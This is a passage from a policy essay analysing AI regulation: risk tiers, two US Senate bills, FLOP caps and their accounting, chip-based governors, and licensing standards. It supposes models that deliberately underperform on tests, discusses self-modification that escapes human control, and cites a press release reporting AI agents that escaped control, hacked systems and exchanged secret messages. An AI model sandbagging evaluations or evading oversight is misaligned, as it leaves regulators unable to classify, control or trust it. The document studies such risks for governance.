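The regulator can treat doubtful cases as strong, which would make it miss fewer real properties but see more that aren't there. If that cut the chance of missing a real property to 2 per cent and raised the chance of seeing an absent one to 20 per cent, about 94 per cent of RT-3 systems would be placed in the right tier. But only 51 per cent of harmless RT-0 systems would stay in RT-0, and 19 per cent of RT-2 systems would move up to RT-3. This is probably worthwhile for general models, but for small narrow programs it would recreate the blanket burden that the tiers are supposed to avoid.

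Mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. A poor scaffold lowers a model's results on tests of both autonomy and expertise, and a model that deliberately underperforms may do so on every test. In the extreme case, the verdicts are always all right or all wrong. The regulator would then place 90 per cent of RT-3 systems correctly, more than if errors were independent, but it would place the other 10 per cent in RT-0, where the scheme requires nothing. With independent errors, only one in 1,000 would be placed there. Using separate teams, tasks and scaffolds for each property would make shared errors less likely.

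### Requiring every trait

A legislator could also use a list of traits without counting them. An all-of rule covers only systems with every trait on the list, and an any-one-of rule covers systems with at least one. A tier system based on counting traits includes both rules, since RT-3 is an all-of class and RT-1 to RT-3 together are an any-one-of class. Two bills in the United States Congress show how the simpler rules work.

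Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, all of the characteristics" on a list of three:

- The AI can enable software or a device to "operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
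- It can enable them to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It can enable them to potentially "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

The requirement about long stretches of time corresponds to strong autonomy, and the one about most domains combines generality with intelligence. Self-modification has no counterpart in the tiers. Like Aguirre's "can easily be made to perform", the phrase "can easily be modified" would keep a developer from escaping the definition by leaving out the scaffold.

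If a system must meet all three requirements to be placed in a tier, a developer can avoid that tier by successfully disputing any one of them. Astra in a scaffold plausibly meets the requirements on autonomy and performance. The dispute would then be entirely about whether it could modify itself in ways that escape oversight, which is probably the hardest of the three to test.

Little in this bill depends on the answer. Its duties apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, who would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI might reach superintelligence, and would propose ways to respond, possibly including nationalisation. Testers would use the bill's definition of superintelligence to decide what to look for, but the bill doesn't ban systems that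 meet it.

The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee the day it was introduced. In June 2026, LegisLetter's page on the bill, *S. 2938*, still listed that as the latest action, and only one of the committee's 28 members had cosponsored it.

### Banning a system for one trait

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

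The wording had changed since the start of the month, when a summary by Sanders and Casar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered AI that could match or exceed humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The Institute defines strong intelligence in a general model in nearly the same words, "across a broad range of tasks". Under the earlier wording, o3 could have counted as superintelligent in early 2025 while being in RT-2 of the Institute's scheme. The newer wording, "most", sets a higher bar, but neither version specifies whether the humans are experts or average adults.

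The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, counts six such characteristics and notes that any one is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any of them, even inside a company. The list includes "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and hacking into computers by circumventing restrictions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

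Schlangen mainly objects that this covers AI already in use. When they introduced the bill, its sponsors said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill never defines "recursive self-improvement", a term it uses once.

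The sponsors argue that the danger has already arrived. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and hacked other companies' systems. It describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover. It also quotes the three companies' earlier promises to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises.

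This is a good argument for rules that apply to today's models, and it rebuts the complaint that the bill punishes AI only for imagined future harm, but it doesn't rebut Schlangen's reading of the text. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of the pause, which covers only systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. But the ban on precursor characteristics is a separate provision, and a ban on possession could make the owners of existing models offenders as soon as it took effect.

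The September summary suggests a milder approach, in which a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee destruction only in the case of superintelligence. Removal may be feasible for narrow skills such as designing pathogens, but it would be much harder for AI research, because a model that writes and debugs code well will speed up research whether or not anyone intended it to.

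Some safety advocates also have reservations. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Neither S. 2938 nor S. 5493 has become law, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

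### The three rules side by side

Applied to the same four systems, the rules give very different results:

| System | The count | S. 2938: superintelligent? | S. 5493: banned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | RT-1 | No | Only if its predictions count as help with biological weapons |
| Robotaxi better than professional drivers | RT-2 | No | Probably not |
| o3 in a chat window | RT-2 | Probably not | Yes, if it can deceive people |
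| Astra in a scaffold | RT-3 | Only if it could modify itself beyond human control | Yes, on the sponsors' own account of current models |

All-of and any-one-of rules also fail in different ways when testers make mistakes. If each test is again 90 per cent accurate and errors are independent, an all-of rule with three traits would miss 27 per cent of the systems it should cover. An any-one-of rule with six traits would catch 94 per cent of systems that have exactly one of them, but it would also wrongly ban 47 per cent of systems that have none, because six tests give six chances of a false alarm. A false alarm under a licence means extra paperwork and delay for the developer, but under a ban backed by prison it is far more serious, so such a ban needs very accurate tests or a very short list.

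An any-one-of rule suits traits that are dangerous by themselves, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon. It makes little sense for autonomy, generality or intelligence, since a robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy and no one needs a licence to own one. A legislator could reasonably use the count for the three broad properties and add a short any-one-of list of dangerous abilities. An ability on the list would move a system up a tier, or stop its release until the developer removes the ability.

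Casar now favours a shorter bill than the one from September. In an interview released on 11 November, he called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, an important priority for the new Congress that might attract Republicans. Such a bill would rest on a single trait, so its effect would depend on how it defined that trait. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen thinks people could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. A numerical threshold would settle that, but Congress would also have to specify how to measure the pace of research with and without the AI.

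## Adding hard limits on computation

Assigning a system to a tier takes judgement. Two careful regulators could put GPT-6 Astra in different tiers because they chose different success rates for the same autonomy test. Computation is much easier to agree on, since a training run takes a definite number of operations and uses physical chips and electricity. Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI*, compares AI chips to enriched uranium, which is also hard to produce. Software, by contrast, can be copied for almost nothing and sent across a border.

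The scheme therefore adds caps on computation, which apply even while a tier is in dispute. If OpenAI spent a year contesting a verdict that Astra is autonomous, only the cap would limit how much larger a successor it could train in the meantime. A cap also works on a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, because a low score doesn't change the FLOP used to train it.

Computation is a weaker guide to danger because, as Aguirre notes, it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The Future of Life Institute's earlier framework (2023) gave computation a larger role, using 10²⁶ FLOP as a trigger for its third tier, for systems with potential for major harm. Under the 2025 scheme, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be in RT-1 if it were strong only in generality.

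### Three lines

Aguirre's plan sets limits at three levels, each with a figure for total computation and another for speed:

| Line | Total | Speed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | The developer reports its figures to a regulator |
| Liability safe harbour | 10²⁶ FLOP or lower | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s or lower | Below this line, the developer can return to fault-based liability |
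| Cap | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Prohibited unless an international agreement lifts the cap |

Developers would at first report well-documented estimates every quarter. Later phases would require more, up to a cryptographic record of the FLOP and FLOP/s behind each output. Developers would also estimate the energy used and money spent on each output, which would let an inspector check the FLOP figure against an electricity bill. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required similar but less detailed reports above 10²⁶ FLOP.

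The plan puts the safe harbour "at least" ten times below the caps, so a legislator could set it lower than the table shows. To qualify for it, a developer would supply credible estimates of computation and would not have to argue about what the model can do.

The two published versions of RT-4 are worded differently. The Future of Life Institute's table covers a system that "uses more than" 10²⁷ FLOP for training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s for inference. The table in *Keep the Future Human* covers any model that "also exceeds" either figure, and "also" could mean that the model has to be in RT-3 before the cap applies. The Institute's wording would prohibit a weather forecasting model trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while the essay's might leave it in RT-1.

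The essay's main text points to the stricter reading, since it would limit the computation behind "any AI model output". That reading is also more useful, because a cap that applied only to RT-3 systems could not take effect until a system had been classified as RT-3, the classification developers are most likely to dispute.

### What the caps allow

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the speed cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days. The reporting line has the same ratio of total computation to speed, so a cluster of 1,000 H100s would also take about 116 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

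The speed cap allows very different numbers of copies depending on the work. Aguirre's own figures in *Keep the Future Human* give this range:

| Work | Speed needed per copy | Copies within the cap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-class model at human reading speed | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Llama 405B, a more efficient model of similar ability, at the same speed | 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | About 330,000 |
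| o3 solving visual puzzles as fast as a person | About 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 1 |

The last row comes from the ARC-AGI puzzles, where o3 probably used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP per puzzle. A competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds.

All of these figures depend on how precisely the chip does its arithmetic. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and Aguirre notes that their speed can vary by a factor of ten or more with the precision and the design. The essay standardises on 16-bit numbers. But it also equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which implies that a B200 is ten times as fast as an H100. At 16 bits it is only about two and a half times as fast, so the comparison seems to assume less precise numbers for the B200. A regulator would have to publish conversion factors before enforcing any cap, because otherwise a developer could change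 its reported total by counting operations at a different precision.

It is also unclear what the speed cap applies to. Aguirre defines the inference rate as the computation behind the next output divided by the time since the last one, then says this is roughly the speed of the whole cluster. If a chatbot company ran a million separate conversations at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, its cluster would run at 10²¹ FLOP/s, ten times the cap, but each conversation would run at only 1/100,000 of the cap. If the conversations don't affect one another, the definition suggests that the lower figure applies.

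A team of agents that exchange messages is one connected system, so its members' speeds add up. A team of 1,000 agents running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each would use a tenth of the speed cap, and 20,000 would reach twice the cap. The cap therefore limits how much computation can work together, not the total number of chips. This matters because chip production is already far beyond the cap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Broadcom's third-quarter shipments of Google's TPUs, one family of AI chips, at the equivalent of 2 million H100s, or 20 times the speed cap.

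Training is even faster. The largest AI data centre in a summary by Epoch AI has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. It would reach the training cap in about 17 days at full speed, or about 50 days at a more realistic third of full speed.

### Tracing every computation behind an output

Developers usually report the computation in the final training run. For any output of a model, Aguirre would count every digital computation whose result, if changed, could have changed that output. This includes the computation that produced the output, the training run, any further training, and the preparation of the data. An earlier computation would also count if it is unclear whether it could have had an effect.

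If one of those inputs came from another AI model, the rule also counts the computation behind that model, and so on back through any earlier models. The tracing stops at any input that a human has significantly changed.

The rule closes a loophole involving distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a company trains a teacher with 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above the cap, and then spends 10²⁴ FLOP training a student on its answers. By the usual count, the student is far below even the reporting line. Under Aguirre's rule, the teacher's computation counts toward the student's total, so the student is over the cap too.

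If a developer trains several models and a person picks one, the computation used to train the rejected models doesn't count toward the chosen model's total. For example, if engineers run ten trials of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and choose the best, its total is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the exemption mentions only human judgement. If a program chose the best, every trial would have influenced the result, so the total would be 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the cap.

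Running a model also adds to the total. When an agent keeps a memory of its earlier work, each output builds on all the previous ones, so the computation adds up. If its training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and it then ran continuously at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, it would reach the cap after about 19 months. A chatbot that starts each conversation without any memory of earlier ones would never accumulate much.

Aguirre says the voluntary guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, are less precise and count less of the computation. The difference between the approaches grows as developers hand more work to AI.

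### When AI writes the code and the data

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. The accounting rule gives very different results depending on what humans do with the agents' work.

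Suppose a laboratory trains a new model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A second model generated part of the training data, and agents running a third model wrote the training code:

| Computation | Engineers substantially rewrite the code | Engineers accept the code unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Training the new model | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Training the model that generated the data | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
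| Training the model that wrote the code | 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Running the coding agents | 0 | 0.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Total | 6 × 10²⁶ | 11.5 × 10²⁶ |

The same model is under the cap in the middle column and over it in the right column. If one older model had done both jobs, its training would count only once, because the rule defines a set of computations and a set has no duplicates.

Neither document defines a "significant" change. Approving code without editing it presumably isn't one, but telling an agent to use a different dataset might be. OpenAI's researchers often have to intervene on longer tasks. If every intervention stopped the tracing, a laboratory could cut its total almost in half with a few brief instructions.

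The strict reading has the opposite problem, because it would eventually put nearly every new model over the cap, regardless of its size. Models learn from text on the web, which contains a great deal of AI output that people posted unedited. Changing what GPT-4 wrote in 2023 would have changed that text, so GPT-4's computation would count toward the totals of most newer models, as would the computation of every later chatbot whose writing reached the web.

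A workable rule would treat training data and code differently. A student model picks up its teacher's abilities from the teacher's answers, so the computation used to train the teacher should count in full toward the student's total if those answers make up more than a small share of the student's training data, perhaps 1 per cent. Code written by a stronger model may make training more efficient, but it doesn't directly transfer that model's abilities. The regulator could count the computation used to write the code and leave out the computation used to train the model that wrote it. It would then have to lower the cap to account for the more efficient training.

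The strict rule has the advantage of giving laboratories a reason to keep engineers involved in building the next model. If that is the aim, a separate rule on human review would be clearer than a FLOP total that depends on who edited which file.

### Which models are over each line

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the best public figures are estimates by Epoch AI:

| Line | Models that Epoch AI places above it |
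|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33 by mid-2025, including GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵), Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) and GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10²⁵) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶), Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | None known |

Epoch found another 22 models that might be above 10²⁵ FLOP. It also searched audio, biology and game-playing models and found none above that threshold. The video generators Sora and Veo 2 are probably above it, so their developers would have to report them even though the Institute doesn't count image generators as general.

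That list stops in mid-2025, and there are no comparable figures for Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or the other leading models of late 2026. Those models are almost certainly above the reporting threshold and very probably above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI earlier projected that about 30 models would be above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

It is unclear whether any model's training has passed the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch's September 2026 summary still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. But Epoch AI (2026) finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If Grok 4 was on that trend, the largest run would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around December 2025 and would now be at about 5 × 10²⁷. Some unofficial estimates put one or two 2026 models slightly above the cap.

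Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a model has passed a compute threshold. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether any model will reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. Its rules rely first on developers' statements, then on Epoch's estimates, and finally on experts. Without compulsory reports, a regulator would have to rely on similar sources.

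The estimates are also rough. When Epoch has to infer a model's training compute from its test scores, the result is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2 it was wrong by a factor of 4.6. Epoch gives a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, so the model could be on either side of the safe-harbour line. Anthropic could settle the question by disclosing the figure, which is a good reason to make the reporting rule law before the others.

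### A cap that weakens every year

When Aguirre proposed the cap in March 2025, it exceeded the training compute of every existing system but was only about twice Grok-3's. Better algorithms have since increased the capability gained per FLOP.

From March 2025 to December 2026 is 21 months, or 1.75 years. At the 2.5-fold yearly gain that Aguirre cites from image recognition, the same result now takes 2.5^1.75, or about 5, times less computation. To hold capability at the level the cap originally allowed, a regulator would have to lower it to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

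| Yearly gain in efficiency | Reduction after 21 months | Cap that holds capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 5 times | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 5 times | 17 times | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10 times | 56 times | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the cap would fall to the original reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by about the spring of 2030. A cap of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would already prohibit Grok-3 and Grok 4. Because Aguirre's cap limits the computation behind any output, it would stop people from running those models and from training similar ones. The regulator would have to either exempt existing models, which would preserve their owners' lead, or ban products that businesses depend on.

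Recent evidence suggests that 2.5 is too low for language models. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that Magic, a small AI company, matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The run cost around $500,000. The saving was 48-fold when measured on private code, 45-fold on new research papers and 127-fold on mathematical reasoning. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, predicted text better than every publicly available open base model.

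The 50-fold figure compares two developers at about the same time, so it isn't a yearly rate. It also covers only text prediction, and the closed laboratories may already have been using similar methods. But it shows that one developer can get far more out of 10²⁷ FLOP than another. By contrast, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A cap would have come closer to stopping Grok 4 than to stopping its more efficient rivals.

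OpenAI's own results support the same conclusion. In November 2026 it published the pretraining loss of its base models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under standard scaling laws, each further reduction takes a larger multiple of computation than the last, so progress should have slowed. Better algorithms and data therefore probably explain much of the acceleration, although larger training runs will have contributed.

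METR's result comes from one company's models and one kind of text. Regulators also can't use it to work out how far to lower the cap unless they know the FLOP used in each run, which is the kind of figure developers would have to report. For now, the fivefold reduction is best treated as a minimum.

Under the plan, an international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could prove their systems safe. But the agency would need its members' agreement each time, and the largest developers would have strong reasons to resist every cut. If the original agreement instead lowered the limit by a set factor each year unless members voted to stop it, those who want a higher limit would be the ones who had to win members' agreement.

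### Models that compute more while they run

OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 raised a different problem in the months before the essay. These reasoning models work through many steps before answering, so developers can improve results by using more computation after training, which a limit on training alone would not cover. Aguirre was asked about this on the Future of Life Institute Podcast in March 2025, in a segment called "Do reasoning models undermine compute governance?"

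*Keep the Future Human* replies that the extra thinking greatly reduces speed. Matching human performance this way takes hundreds or thousands of times more FLOP/s, which the speed cap limits. The essay accepts that DeepSeek showed how to do this without any secret method, but says that R1 doesn't affect its core claims.

The reply is right about speed but weaker on ability. Suppose a hard puzzle takes 10²² FLOP, which a system running at the speed cap would solve in 100 seconds. A system running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the speed of the reporting line and far below the cap, would reach the same answer in just under three hours. Aguirre's total limit also covers computation at run time, but 10²² FLOP uses only a hundred-thousandth of it. The speed cap can prevent a system that thinks much faster than its supervisors, or a very large number of connected copies.

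The speed cap may also weaken faster than the training cap. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If the computation needed fell as fast as the cost, it would drop 81-fold in two years even at the lowest rate. The cap would then allow about 80 copies of a system that could solve o3's puzzles at human speed, instead of one.

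FLOP/s also leaves out memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, both of which affect how fast an agent runs. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. By the end of the year, each FLOP/s therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work, an increase that a FLOP/s meter would not detect.

### What caps and tiers each catch

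Caps and tiers fail on different systems, which is the best argument for having both. These hypothetical examples assume that the regulator enforces the cap for every model:

| System | Tier | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training that underperforms on every test | Too low | Prohibits it |
| Agent that matches professionals after 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training | RT-3 | Allows it |
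| 50,000 agents in one team, each using 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | Correct only if the regulator tests the whole team | Prohibits it at that speed |
| Small student of a teacher that was over the cap | Depends on the student's abilities | Prohibits it, if the developer reports the teacher |

The cap matters most when tests are unreliable. When test verdicts were right 90 per cent of the time, the tiers misplaced more than a quarter of true RT-3 systems, and a cap would at least limit the size of those systems. Because the tiers depend on what a system can do, they matter most when efficiency improves quickly. If the cap stays at 10²⁷ FLOP, regulators will have to rely on them more each year. Neither the cap nor the tiers help much with a small, narrow model that has one dangerous skill.

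### Building the limits into chips

Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key, so it could sign messages, run only approved software, and ask a remote "governor" for permission to continue. A governor could sell computation in small instalments and switch a model off by withholding the next one. It could limit the size of a cluster by restricting which chips may connect, and check a chip's location by timing its replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Clusters with fast connections and more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission, and several governments could share control by requiring signatures from a minimum number of them. Phones already use similar hardware to lock themselves when stolen. Enforcement would be easier because one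 firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips and another, TSMC, manufactures most of them. But the locks would be most reliable in later generations of hardware, and chips already in data centres would have to rely on software updates.

### Agreements built on computation

Other plans rely more on central control or on lower limits. Aguirre describes *A Narrow Path*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, as more centralised than the tiers. It would channel all frontier development through one international body and use outright bans instead of graded conditions. Aguirre would support it too but thinks it would take even more political will. Under *A Narrow Path*, a regulator wouldn't have to decide whether a company's frontier model was in RT-2 or RT-3, because the company couldn't build one on its own.

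A draft international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, with the United States and China leading, goes furthest on computation. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, along with any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need monitoring. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Its thresholds are far below most others in law or in prominent proposals:

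| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Draft agreement: monitoring begins |
| 10²³ FLOP | EU: one of the signs of a general-purpose model |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft agreement: ban |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Aguirre: reporting; EU: presumption of systemic risk; S. 5493: pause |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | S. 2938: compulsory testing programme; Aguirre: highest possible safe harbour |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre and the Institute: cap |

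The draft agreement would ban training another GPT-4, which used about 20 times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Its low threshold for monitoring clusters makes sense alongside the ban, because someone training in secret on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach the limit. A cluster at Aguirre's reporting threshold, with 1,000 H100s, would reach it in under 12 days.

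Even this limit might not hold capability constant. Magic's run that matched DeepSeek's model used roughly 10²³ FLOP, which the draft agreement would allow under monitoring, and the larger run that beat the open models was close to the ban at around 10²⁴. To address this, the draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. In principle that solves the problem, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can monitor research, and the restriction would reach ordinary academic work on algorithms.

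The choice between the two approaches depends on how much computation a dangerous system needs. If superintelligence takes more than 10²⁷ FLOP, Aguirre's cap prevents it without restricting most of the industry. If an efficient laboratory could build it with 10²⁵, the cap would not stop it, and only something close to the draft agreement would. The evidence from 2026 makes the lower figure more plausible than it was when Aguirre wrote, though no one knows how much is needed.

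Any of these limits would need China's participation. Aguirre's plan starts with an American pause on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, which the government could lift if other countries refused to follow. It then moves to an agreement and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses its own Ascend chips, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. If the largest is at least as powerful as 700,000 H100s, Horinger is at least as powerful as about 49,000.

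At full speed, that many chips would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight months. Epoch AI puts the longest economically sensible training run at around nine months, so one site running on Chinese chips could narrowly exceed the training cap, and locks that only American chip designers install would not stop it.

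## Deciding what each tier must show to get a licence

A model that stays under the computation caps still needs a licence unless it is in RT-0. The Future of Life Institute published its requirements in February 2025, and Aguirre published a revised set a month later in *Keep the Future Human*. The two versions match on training and differ on deployment:

| Tier | Before training (both versions) | Before deployment, February 2025 | Before deployment, March 2025 |
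|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, with red-teaming | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Registration with a national authority | An assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level | A safety case that does the same, plus independent audits with red-teaming |
| RT-3 | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal verification, meaning mathematical proof, that the system meets set specifications | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk and meets the specifications |

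In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find out how it fails. They may use only its inputs and outputs ("black-box") or also inspect its internal numbers ("white-box"). The RT-3 specifications cover cybersecurity, controllability, robustness to malicious use and a kill switch that nobody can remove. Aguirre added alignment with human values.

### From proof to a safety case

Under the February version, the developer of an RT-3 system would have had to prove mathematically that people can control it and that it will never resist being turned off. The Institute expected AI to start writing programs that come with such proofs and that developers could use in place of "unverifiable black-box neural networks". Every leading general model is a neural network, so none could have got an RT-3 licence under this rule, however much other evidence its developer had.

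Aguirre writes that formal proof currently works only for quite short programs and simple properties, and the March version allows a safety case instead. Accepting a safety case means acknowledging that nobody can yet supply the proof, and that a regulator who wants to license any RT-3 system has to accept some chance of failure. The change probably also made it possible to require alignment with human values, since nobody knows how to write those values as a formula a computer could check.

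The drawback is that RT-2 and RT-3 now look much alike, because developers in both tiers would have to show that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. RT-3 adds the specifications and the word "guaranteeing", but Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability and a reason to believe it, and a good RT-2 safety case would also contain both. A regulator could restore the difference by authorising a much lower level of risk at RT-3, but neither document gives a level for either tier.

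### Audits and access

Current methods are enough to meet the RT-1 requirement. An auditor can compare AlphaFold's predictions with measured protein shapes, or run a trading bot on past market data. Aguirre's lighter version suits this tier better because the tier includes many harmless programs, and it would be hard to justify compulsory audits in every country where someone uses an auction bot.

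In the March version, audits are compulsory at RT-2, where auditors would need much more from the developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) whose staff began assessing the company from inside in November 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the founder of one safety research group said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff OpenAI has not approved in advance.

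Auditors on these terms could still find many of a model's failures, since that mainly requires access to the model, but they would find it harder to check whether safeguards work as the company describes. A law could set auditors' access. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give them access to unredacted records, systems and personnel. Developers could narrowly limit this access to protect trade secrets, but the auditor would have to describe any material limit in its report.

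### Putting a number on major harm

The Institute takes its RT-2 requirement from nuclear power. It writes that US plants may operate only if government-appointed experts approve a company study that puts the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. The US regulator's usual benchmark for core damage is looser, at about one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and its one-in-a-million guideline is for a large release of radioactivity. With 100 reactors, those rates mean about one damaged core a century and one large release every 10,000 years. An AI regulator would likewise have to specify the event and the period along with the number.

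Nuclear engineers estimate these risks without waiting for accidents. They break an accident into the failures that would cause it, estimate how likely each one is, and multiply the probabilities. If a pump fails once in 1,000 uses and so does its backup, both fail together once in a million uses, provided the failures are independent.

Repeated testing alone wouldn't show that an AI system's failure rate is low enough. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A chatbot with a failure rate of one in a million and 100 million conversations a day would still fail in about 100 of them.

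A developer would therefore also have to multiply the figures for each step. Suppose 50 groups a year try to use a model to plan a major attack, its guardrails fail against one in 100 of them, and in one in 500 of those cases the model's help turns a failed attack into a successful one. The risk is 50 × 0.01 × 0.002, or one in 1,000 a year. If the last two figures could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true risk could be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Nuclear engineers can narrow such ranges with decades of records on pumps and valves, but AI companies replace their models every few months, so they have less time to collect comparable data.

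*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), published in June by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports the results of a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. It recommends numerical estimates where possible, and structured scenarios where the error bars are unacceptably large. According to the paper, cybersecurity is the most promising field for numerical estimates, because incident reports already exist and small harms will probably appear before large ones. The severity of losing control of an AI system is much harder to estimate, since the possible outcomes vary widely.

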